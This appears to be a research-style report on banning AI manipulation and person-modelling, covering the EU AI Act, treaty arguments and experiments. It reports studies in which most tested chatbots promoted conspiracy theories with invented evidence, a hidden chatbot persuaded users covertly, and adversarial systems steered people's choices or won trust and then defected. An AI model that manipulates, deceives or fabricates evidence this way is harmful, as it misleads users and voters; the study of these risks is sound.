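### Changes and enforcement up to December 2026

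The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left the manipulation bans in place. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December.

The new prohibitions are worth copying for how they treat general-purpose models, which can produce forbidden material although nobody built them for it. Under the rules described in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a developer breaks the law if the forbidden images are the system's intended purpose, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A user breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of making such images. The legislators chose to ban the practice rather than the capability, writing that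 the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images.

An influence ban could use the same structure. A chatbot's developer would have to take reasonable steps to stop it manipulating people, and a campaign that used it to deceive voters would be responsible for the deception. But a manipulative conversation is much harder to recognise than a forbidden image, which an inspector can usually identify by looking at it. Skladany argued that slow manipulation by a chatbot may leave nothing to flag.

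A company that breaks an Article 5 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, including start-ups, Jarovsky notes that the limit is the lower of the two. A start-up with €10 million in yearly turnover could be fined at most €700,000, even if investors valued it at billions.

Enforcement has started slowly. Member states had until August 2025 to name their national authorities, but the AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* counted only eight countries with a listed contact point by March 2026. The Commission gained new powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers concern the duties of companies that develop general-purpose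 models, whereas enforcing Article 5 is mostly a job for national regulators. No fine for AI manipulation appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026. Companies may be complying, regulators may not be looking, or the three elements may be too hard to prove, and outsiders have no good way to tell which.

### Where Article 5 falls short

Critics complain that the Act doesn't define "subliminal". It is unclear whether the word covers only stimuli that people cannot perceive, or also things they see without realising the effect. Every user can see the order of posts in a feed, for example, but hardly any know the reason for it. One reply is that the definition matters little, because the ban also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques. That works well for deception, since a regulator can check whether a statement was false, but less well for manipulation, because someone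 still has to decide which techniques are "purposefully manipulative". The Commission's guidelines help, but companies and regulators will know much more after the first few court cases.

The vulnerability ban covers only weaknesses that come from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but a good model of a person can find others. Someone may spend recklessly after arguments with their sister, or agree to almost anything when they haven't slept. Shaheed reported that loan apps in Kenya had allegedly searched users' phone data to predict when they were most vulnerable to predatory credit offers. Many of those users were presumably poor, so a rule like the EU's might protect them. A wealthy person who received the same offer during a sleepless night would have to rely on the general manipulation ban, and if the offer was truthful, it would be hard to identify a forbidden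 technique.

Legislators could close this gap by extending the ban to the use of any weakness that a system infers about an individual. But good salespeople, teachers and doctors also adjust to the person in front of them. A tutoring program that learns that a pupil gives up when she is tired, and saves the hard questions for the morning, is also using a weakness it inferred, and differs from the lender only in its purpose.

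People who think manipulation is wrong in itself criticize the harm threshold. The threshold also handles political manipulation poorly. Suppose a campaign uses deceptive chatbots on ten million voters and changes one vote in a hundred. No single voter has lost money or become ill, yet 100,000 votes have changed, which is enough to decide many elections. The Act counts harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that the electorate as a whole was harmed, but that case would be hard to win.

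Defenders of the harm threshold reply that without it, the ban would cover trivial cases, such as the hotel website's notice that only two rooms are left, and that consumer and data protection law already deal with many of those. This reply is fair for most commerce but less convincing for elections. The EU evidently doesn't think every prohibition needs a harm test, since it left one out of the bans on emotion recognition and intimate images. A drafter could keep the threshold for advertising and drop it for deceiving voters.

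The Act's most serious gap as a model for a treaty is that it excludes military and national security uses. DLA Piper (2025) confirms that the Act's general exceptions also apply to the prohibited practices. An intelligence service that used AI to manipulate voters in another country would therefore fall outside Article 5, regardless of its technique or the harm it caused. The EU has a legal reason for this exclusion, because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states. States negotiating a treaty among themselves would not face that limit and could cover these uses, though they are reluctant to do so.

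The right to freedom of thought doesn't fill the gap either. It is absolute, so a state can't use national security to justify violating it. But the covenant obliges each state to respect the rights of people within its territory and jurisdiction, and it is doubtful whether that covers voters reading messages on their phones in another country. A treaty against manipulation would add the most protection against what governments do to one another's citizens, where both existing laws are weakest.

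### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the best-known recent appeal for international prohibitions on AI. Its organisers launched it in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting, with more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce them strongly. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026.

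The call mentions large-scale manipulation, including of children, among the dangers of AI, but the organisers' examples of possible red lines do not include it. The nearest examples are bans on social scoring, mass surveillance, and AI systems that make people believe they are dealing with a human being. The last of these would prohibit one kind of deception without requiring anyone to define manipulation. It would also be comparatively easy to apply, since an inspector could ask a chatbot whether it is human and check the answer. But it would not stop a chatbot that admits to being a machine from manipulating people in other ways.

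## The case against an international ban

Hardly anyone has argued against a treaty banning AI that models or influences people, because no draft exists. Most of the arguments against a ban come from discussions of related subjects, such as a state law on election videos or chatbots that correct false beliefs. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, came closest to addressing a ban directly. They thought highly persuasive AI could contribute to people losing control of their own future, but they expected that prohibiting it "would likely come at a high cost".

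### Lost benefits

Burtell and Woodside argued that almost anything can persuade. Thailand's government, for example, supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope that foreigners will think better of the country. A ban on all persuasion by AI would have to cover a large share of AI systems or leave many loopholes.

A ban on modelling individuals would be much broader than a ban on influencing them, and it would prohibit many useful systems. A language app that estimates which words a learner is about to forget models a person. So does a program that predicts when a recovering alcoholic is likely to drink again and messages him beforehand. Drafters could exempt education and medicine, as Skladany would, but that would give developers of forbidden systems a reason to call them tutors.

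The benefit with the most experimental support is correcting false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment in which Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. They rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100, then had a three-round conversation, either with GPT-4 Turbo instructed to talk them out of it or with a chatbot that discussed something unrelated. Confidence fell by about 20 percent in the first group. The effect was still present two months later and appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

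In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the study, a warning to readers that stops short of a retraction. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September, covering 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief was still about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments. This outside replication is reassuring because members of the original team ran most of the later trials.

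One of these, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, tested a harder case, with 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points more than a conversation about working from home. Just telling people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory lowered it much less. About a month later, 49 percent of the effect remained by the study's main measure. The effect shrank mostly because belief also fell in the comparison group, which had received no debunking. Among people who had talked to the debunking chatbot, average belief fell from 82 to 67, then rose only to 70.

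Other trials covered politics. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, the strongest believers changed their minds the most. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a trial with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when there was little settled evidence to cite. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter theories at this early stage too. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that such conversations reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. A drop of that size would leave someone who started in the middle of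 a group of believers less convinced than about two-thirds of the group.

All of these results come from surveys that paid people to take part. Outside such surveys, believers would have to choose to talk to a debunking chatbot, and it isn't obvious why many would.

These benefits would mostly survive an influence ban, because the conversations work by persuasion, not manipulation. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one ingredient of the conversation at a time to see which mattered. The full version lowered belief by 10.9 points, compared with 3.8 points when they told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. Neither shortening the replies nor presenting the conversation as a debate made a detectable difference, though the groups were small and the study could have missed a loss of less than about half the effect.

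The original design might have broken a strict influence ban because the researchers told participants they would be talking to a neutral AI, when it had instructions to change their minds. In *Just the Facts*, they told one group the truth in advance, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. A rule against hiding a chatbot's purpose would therefore probably reduce the effect only slightly.

The effect of a modelling ban on debunking is less clear and would depend on the ban's scope. The chatbot has to know what the particular believer thinks because, as one of the researchers told MIT Sloan, the arguments for a theory "differ from believer to believer". In the antisemitism trial, 60 percent of the claims supporting the "Great Replacement" theory came from only one participant each. But participants typed in those claims themselves, so nobody had to predict anything about them. A second experiment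 in *Just the Facts*, using GPT-5.2, replaced the conversation with one message written for the individual and kept about 79 percent of the effect. Hopkins and colleagues also tried fitting the arguments to each person's values, which worked no better than fitting them to the person's claims. A narrow ban aimed at systems like Simile's digital twins could allow debunking to continue, but a ban on any chatbot that adapts to its user would end it.

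Supporters of a ban have a good reply, which is that the same conversations can spread conspiracy theories. A country that allows AI persuasion for the sake of debunking would also get AI that promotes these theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory. In the first, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argued either for the theory or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information.

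However, the third experiment suggests that a rule can preserve most of the benefit and remove most of the harm. The researchers instructed an ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The model still lowered belief by 11.0 points when told to argue against a theory. When told to argue in favour, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. The 4.6-point increase came largely from true facts that the model selected and arranged to mislead, which a ban on false statements would not cover.

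Lost benefits are therefore a strong argument against banning models of people, and a weak one against banning manipulation.

### Free expression

Democracy depends on citizens changing one another's minds, so a government that can ban influence can use that power to ban opposition. Christopher Kohls, an American online political satirist, won a version of this argument in court. In 2024 he used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign ad. California then passed a law against materially deceptive AI content about elections, and Kohls sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October because it covered parody and criticism that the US Constitution protects.

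California at least has courts that can overrule its legislators. Under a treaty, each government would write its own law against manipulation, and some would write it to serve their own interests. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots with human-like personalities. The draft prohibits setting emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions, a rule that supporters of an influence ban would welcome. But it also prohibits content that harms the nation's honour or spreads rumours that disrupt social order. A government that enforced both rules could accurately tell the treaty's other members that it had banned AI manipulation.

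Debunking has the same problem. Some conspiracies are real, and a minister who is taking bribes has reason to call the accusation a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an AI fact-checker rate the theories their participants named, and it classed 2 percent as true. A rule about truthful AI can work only if someone first decides which theories are true, and in many countries that would be the government.

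A ban would also conflict with existing human rights law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to receive information and ideas "regardless of frontiers". A treaty against influencing foreigners would have to make exceptions for foreign broadcasters, human rights groups and exiles, who all want to change what people in another country believe. Some of them now use AI to do it.

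The best reply is that a treaty can restrict governments without giving them new powers over anyone else. For example, states could promise not to use AI to pose as another country's citizens or to send its voters fabricated evidence. Such a promise would not restrict dissidents, whose own government usually does the manipulating. It would also ban particular methods regardless of the opinion they were used to promote, so nobody would have to decide which opinions were true. Some claims would still have to be judged true or false, and an authoritarian government might cite the treaty to justify a censorship law, though such governments already pass those laws.

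The free-expression argument is a serious objection to a treaty that makes states police what private people say with AI, but a much weaker one to a ban on modelling individual minds. Predicting what a citizen thinks is not speech in any ordinary sense, and a government that can do it reliably can find its opponents before they say anything. People who care most about dissent therefore have some reason to prefer a ban on modelling to a ban on influence.

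### Other ways to control manipulation

An opponent can accept that AI manipulation is dangerous and still think a treaty is the wrong way to address it. Developers already treat manipulation as a risk to test for, much as they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be likely to result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, in which people discuss policy, money or health with a model that is secretly trying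 to sway them. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, its leading model at the time, had not reached the level.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework. It said it would handle the risk through rules on how its models behave and what customers may use them for, which forbade political campaigning. OpenAI then signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, which lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. Signing committed OpenAI to a duty it had just dropped from its own framework. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

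In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, have also developed a risk framework that covers manipulation, among other risks. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten new models and found that recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were much better at persuasion than earlier ones. They also tried a form of training that reduced shifts of opinion by up to 62 percent. But in these tests one language model tried to persuade another, and the training is meant to make a model harder to sway, which is very different from protecting a person.

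It is hard to tell from these documents what a model will do. In their last experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked four leading models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence, with each company's normal safeguards in place. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97 percent of conversations and Grok 4 in 94 percent. Google had a manipulation level in its framework, but its Gemini 3 Pro complied in 88 percent of conversations, and 89 percent of the claims it made for the theories were false. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, but its GPT-5.2 was the only model that mostly refused. It complied in 21 percent of conversations, and people who talked to it came away 14 points less convinced of the theories.

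Google's level concerns severe harm, and one conversation about chemtrails falls far short of that, so this isn't quite a contradiction. Opponents of a treaty can fairly cite GPT-5.2 as proof that a company can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, while supporters can reply that the other three models prove companies often don't make the effort. A national law requiring every developer to match the best result would satisfy both sides, at least for models that the developer runs itself.

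Disclosure duties are another alternative. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This is cheap but does little to make people harder to persuade. Burtell and Woodside predicted this in 2023, and in *Just the Facts*, people who knew that an AI would try to persuade them changed their minds nearly as much as the others. The persuasion in that study was honest, so a warning may help more against dishonest persuasion, but that can't be assumed.

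American states have gone further for companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or partner. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires these products to look for signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires similar safeguards, adds break reminders for children and lets injured users sue. The Chinese draft would require chatbots to suggest a pause after two hours. These measures cover the setting where a manipulative system might have the most information about its target, without having to define manipulation in general.

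Older law also helps, up to a point. Burtell and Woodside thought that if deceived users could win damages, companies would be much more careful about releasing persuasive but untruthful systems. They also noticed a weakness in the American rules on deceptive advertising. Regulators ignore "puffery", such as calling a product the best ever, because customers know not to take it seriously from an advertiser. But people might take the same claim more seriously from an assistant they have trusted for a year.

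There is some evidence that a company would struggle to manipulate its users in secret. For eight weeks, Velez and colleagues ran an ordinary-looking chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views on universal basic income, and those views barely changed. Users who got the biased version were somewhat more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues add that hidden persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors could ask it the same questions at intervals and check whether its answers change.

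Together these measures are a serious alternative to a treaty aimed at companies, but they offer little protection against governments. Company frameworks and the EU's ban on manipulation don't bind intelligence services. Auditors can't test a chatbot they don't know exists, and a foreign agency posing as a voter's neighbour won't comply with a disclosure rule. Anyone who opposes a treaty because better instruments exist has to explain which of them would restrain another state.

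### One-sided restraint

The remaining argument is that a ban would restrain only the people who obey it. Burtell and Woodside warned that if governments bar companies from persuasive AI, the power to persuade "may shift toward state or criminal actors". National rules would do little about foreign campaigns, because few countries can control the internet traffic that crosses their borders. Burtell and Woodside also considered restricting the technology to a few responsible users, but thought countries would not trust one another with it. They acknowledged that a universal moratorium with real enforcement might avoid this problem.

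Suppose that two rival states each gain 3 units of advantage from manipulating the other's voters, and that a state whose voters are manipulated loses 5. Both would prefer mutual restraint, which leaves each at 0, to mutual manipulation, which leaves each at 3 − 5 = −2. But each state is 3 units better off if it cheats, whatever the other does, so a promise alone won't hold. A treaty deters cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds 3 units. With a one in four chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 12.

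Violations are harder to detect with AI than with many weapons. Burtell and Woodside pointed out that a stolen model, unlike a centrifuge, can be copied across the internet. In 2023 they estimated that running an open model the size of GPT-3 on rented computers cost less than $20 an hour. A state could therefore sign the treaty, end manipulation research in its own laboratories and still use someone else's model.

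This argument applies to every kind of ban, but its assumption that a complying state is left exposed is only partly true. A country that gives up missiles may lose its means of deterring an attack, but one that gives up manipulating foreigners can still protect its own voters by finding a campaign, exposing it and correcting its claims, all of which would stay legal under an influence ban. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants in the first experiment that the chatbot had misled them and had an AI rebut its false claims, belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. A real victim would have to wait much longer for a correction and might never see one. Debunking also had a larger effect than promotion on what people said they would post. After a debunking conversation, the share who said they would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, while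 no model that argued for a theory raised it by more than 9.

A country that gave up AI models of people would be worse off. Its health service and schools would lose useful software, and its companies would lose customers to rivals in countries that had not signed. It might also be less able to identify which of its citizens a foreign campaign was likely to target.

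## Does predicting a person give the means to steer them?

Supporters of a modelling ban and supporters of an influence ban disagree mainly about how hard it is to change what someone will do once you can predict it. Kumar and Garrabrant thought it was easy, but they had no experiment to prove it. Later work suggests that it is easy with some predictors and hard with others, and that people can also be steered without a model of them.

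### Turning a predictor into an influence system

Write p(a | i, m) for the probability that person i takes action a after receiving message m. A predictor estimates this number. To turn it into an influence system, its owner picks the action they want and, as Simile's customers can, sends whichever message scores highest:

m*(i) = the message m that maximises p(a | i, m)

A language model can write the candidate messages, so the search may cover thousands.

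Suppose a pharmacy wants two patients, Ana and Ben, to collect their tablets. It has three possible messages, and its predictor gives these (invented) probabilities that each patient will turn up:

| Message | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.475 |
| A cheaper version is available | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Stopping raises your risk of a stroke | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.600 |

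The pharmacy should tell Ana about the price and Ben about the stroke, which gives an average of 0.675, 20 percentage points better than the plain reminder. Sending both patients the stroke message would achieve 12.5 of those points, so only 7.5 come from treating them differently. Trials are needed to measure how much personalisation adds to real persuasion.

Some models of a person can't be used to search for ways to steer them. A bank's scoring tool estimates p(repay | i), the probability that person i will repay a loan, without taking a message m as input. The bank can use it to decide who gets a loan, but not to find the words that would make someone take one. Simile's twins do accept a stimulus as input, so their owner can search for one that is predicted to get the desired response. A modelling ban would prohibit both.

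### Why ordinary predictions mislead

The search works only if the probabilities describe what each message would cause, and a company's existing records often don't show that. Suppose the pharmacy has 100 reliable patients and 100 forgetful ones. A phone call raises a reliable patient's chance of collecting their tablets from 80 to 85 percent, and a forgetful patient's from 20 to 40 percent. The staff call 90 of the forgetful patients and only 10 of the reliable ones. Although the calls help both groups, only 44.5 percent of the patients they call collect their tablets, compared with 74 percent of the rest.

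A predictor trained on these records would correctly predict lower adherence for patients who got a call. If the pharmacy used those predictions to decide whether to call, it would stop making calls that help every patient. A predictor also trained on data about who was forgetful would avoid this mistake, but records rarely contain everything the staff noticed.

A randomised trial solves the problem by deciding with a lottery who gets the message. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, define the effect on people with characteristics x as

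τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where Y(1) is what a person would do with the message, Y(0) is what they would do without it, and E means the average. Nobody can observe both for the same person. But a lottery makes the two groups alike apart from the message, so the difference between their average outcomes gives the effect.

Athey and her colleagues analysed a trial with more than 53,000 students at community colleges in New York, some of whom got texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied early from 37 to 43 percent. The researchers then estimated the effect of reminding only half of the students. Reminding those whom a predictor rated least likely to apply would have raised the share from 36.5 to only about 38.5 percent, which is worse than picking half at random. Reminding those with the largest estimated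 effects would have raised it to 41.2 percent, about 68 percent of the gain from reminding everyone. The reminders worked best on students who already had a fair chance of applying, and least on those who were least likely to apply.

With a little experimental data, the same forecasts that had led to bad targeting became a good tool for choosing whom to influence, so the earlier result is weaker support for keeping prediction legal than it seems. The researchers' best method assumed that a reminder shifts every student's log-odds of applying by the same amount, and took the size of that shift from the trial. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are their logarithm.) A shift of 0.5, for example, moves a student from 10 to 15 percent, from 50 to 62, or from 95 to 97, so students in the middle gain most. This method achieved about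 75 percent of the full gain, more than a much more elaborate method that estimated effects directly.

A predictor learns from messages that people have already received, so it may also badly misjudge unfamiliar ones. Searching through thousands of candidates makes this worse, because the highest-scoring message is often one that the predictor overrates. The owner therefore has to test the top-scoring messages on real people and retrain the predictor on the results.

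Someone who wants to steer people usually needs experiments as well as predictions, which fits Park's view that randomised trials are the most valuable training data. This strengthens the case for an influence ban, since a law can regulate experiments on people. But anyone can reuse public results, as Simile did when it trained on experiments from the Open Science Framework.

### An adversary trained on simulated people

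*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) is the best demonstration that a predictor can become a steering tool. In its main experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares and after each choice saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, a computer decided which squares would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, so neither square was better, and a player with no preference would choose each about half the time. Unknown to the players, the computer was designed to make them choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

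Training such a system directly on people would take far too many games, so the researchers first fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played without an opponent trying to steer them. The network predicted a player's next choice from that player's earlier choices and rewards. The researchers then froze the network and trained a second system, the adversary, against it. The adversary earned a reward whenever the simulated player chose the target, and it improved by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of training steps.

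Finally, they tried the adversary on 157 new people. The network followed each person's choices, and the adversary used the network's internal state to decide where to put the next reward. These people chose the target 70 percent of the time.

Simulated games show how the adversary did this. It put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary then put a reward on the other square, which they had just left.

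A more accurate model of the player made the steering much more effective. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that imitates people poorly. This adversary got the network fitted to people to make the target choice only 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the adversary trained on that network. The drop from 76 percent in simulation to 70 percent with real people may reflect differences between the two groups of players. It may also reflect the same problem as with unfamiliar messages, since an adversary can push people into situations that the predictor never saw in training.

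The network had no data on the 157 people before they started playing. It had learned how people in general play, and it modelled each player from a few minutes of observation. A modelling ban limited to systems trained on a particular person's records would not cover it.

Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the same method can serve fair outcomes, and they tested this in a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could give some or all of it to an AI partner. The partner received three times that amount and decided how much to give back. The researchers trained one partner to earn as much as possible and another to equalize the two players' totals. The greedy partner repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut its repayments, and gave back nothing in the last round. The fair partner ended with a smaller gap between the players than either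 the greedy partner or one that repaid at random. The researchers trained both partners against the same predictor, so an inspector who examined only the predictor could not have known which goal it was used for.

These were games for pennies in which the computer controlled everything the player could learn about the squares. A voter also hears from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, so a 20-point shift in this game is weak evidence of how far anyone could move an election.

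Researchers are now also using simulated people to train AI for conversation. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that persuaders trained against a mixture of simulated listeners changed beliefs more, on cases not used in training, than persuaders trained only against listeners who weigh evidence by the rules of probability. The gains seem to have come from tactics such as anticipating counterarguments. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) argues that a psychologically realistic simulator can also provide the feedback that trains the persuader, removing the need for an expensive separate judge. If so, any improvement in simulating people would also help train systems to persuade them. But *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*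 (2026) warns that simulated users can be biased and that their behaviour can drift. A persuader trained on them may learn to exploit the quirks of a language model without getting better at persuading people.

### Quit-smoking messages

*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used real messages meant to help people quit smoking. The participants were 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 who were trying or planning to quit. Each rated ten messages, drawn at random from 124, on the quality of the content and on how much the message would help with cravings and with quitting. The researchers gave language models each smoker's profile and seven of their ratings, then asked the models to predict the other three.

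The best digital twins predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 45 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the question. Language models that weren't given the smoker's earlier ratings did so at most 39 percent of the time. When the researchers merged the five points into negative, neutral and positive, the best twins were right 66 to 75 percent of the time. On average, people also rated the messages that the models picked higher than randomly chosen ones, and less than half a point below the best possible selection.

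A health app could use these twins directly in the formula for m*. The smokers rated messages drawn at random, so the mistake about phone calls doesn't arise here. But the twins predict ratings, and a smoker can rate a message highly and still smoke soon afterwards. Han and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may not capture what people do, and they call for studies in real use. Simile's twins have the same weakness whenever they predict survey answers instead of behaviour.

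### Predictions that alter what they predict

Prediction can also change people when nobody is trying to. If a video service predicts that someone will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes them more likely to watch it. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be empty, drivers take that road and fill it. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues described this effect mathematically and called it performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the work that followed.

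Let θ be a new model, φ the model that a company uses now, and D(θ) the way people behave once the company has switched to θ. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error when people behave according to D. After the switch, the company's error is Risk(θ, D(θ)), which splits into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the brackets measures the new model's error in predicting people as they are now, and a company reduces it by learning about them. The part in brackets measures how much that error changes because the people have changed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing this part "steering".

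Suppose half of a service's users watch cooking videos, and the service can't tell which half, so its guesses are wrong 50 percent of the time. A new model predicts that everyone will watch them, so the service fills every feed with cooking videos, and soon 90 percent of users watch. The error has dropped from 50 to 10 percent entirely because the service steered its users, and it knows no more about any individual than before.

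Whether this happens depends on how a company trains its models. Ordinary retraining fits a model to the latest data and doesn't account for how the model will change people. The model can still settle at a point where the data no longer contradict it, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber. But if a company tries several versions on separate groups of users and keeps the one with the lowest error, it favors versions that steer users toward their predictions as much as versions that learn to predict users better.

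A high accuracy score can't rule out steering. Economists proved in the 1950s that if people respond smoothly enough to a published forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication, and sometimes several would. If people go to a festival only when they expect a crowd, forecasts of 20 percent and 80 percent attendance might both turn out to be right, so a forecaster could raise attendance by publishing the higher one and still be accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly shows that predictions can match outcomes exactly and still lead to poor results. An auditor looking for steering would therefore need records of how users' behaviour changed, as well as the model's error rate.

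A prediction can steer people only if it reaches them or affects what they see. A digital twin that answers questions inside a laboratory changes nobody's behaviour until someone acts on its answers. A company that controls what millions of people see can also steer them much further than a small one can. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that such firms can push whole populations towards more profitable behaviour. Researchers are developing ways to foresee these effects before a company releases a model, but *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) warns that a firm could use the same understanding to exploit those effects.

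### Influence without a model of the person

The game with two squares also provides the best evidence that steering doesn't require a fitted model of the player. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to test whether mathematical models or psychological intuition would steer people better. Teams could fix all the rewards in advance or write a program that reacted to each player's choices. The rules again required 25 rewards on each side, and 3,521 people played.

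A hand-written rule got more target choices than any other entry. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) designed it around people's liking for regularity, as they explain in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. The rule first rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, and so on, so players felt they were working out a pattern. If a player tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they came back. Players chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, almost exactly the figure that Dezfouli's adversary achieved with a neural network and extensive training, though the comparison is loose because the players were different. On average, players won about as much as they would have by choosing at random.

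The competition's organisers reached the opposite conclusion. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) write that mathematical models were the most successful method, but they seem to be comparing only the schedules that teams fixed in advance. The best of those schedules came from a model called CATIE, which did significantly better than intuition, according to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*. But *Behind RaCaS*, by one of the designers of the hand-written rule, reports that their own intuitive schedule reached about 64 percent, not significantly different from the winner. In any case, CATIE describes how people in general choose, and a fixed schedule can't adapt to individuals.

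Another of Dezfouli's experiments shows the same thing with AI. People had to press a key whenever they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. An AI adversary rearranged the symbols without seeing anyone's responses or having any other information about them. This raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7, a small effect.

This is a serious problem for a modelling ban. It would still allow a hand-written rule, a fixed schedule or a reminder tested on 10,000 strangers, because none of them predicts what an identified individual will do. It might also allow the trial-and-error algorithms that worried trevor.

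There is a mathematical reason to think that more versatile influence systems can't avoid modelling people. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an AI agent that can achieve many different goals, each with up to n steps in a row, and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can extract a predictive model of its environment. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, again and again, and infer from its choices which goal is more achievable. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, the extracted estimate is wrong by at most

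√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent handles 51-step goals and succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the estimate for an event with a true probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.14. The error shrinks as the agent gets better or its goals get longer.

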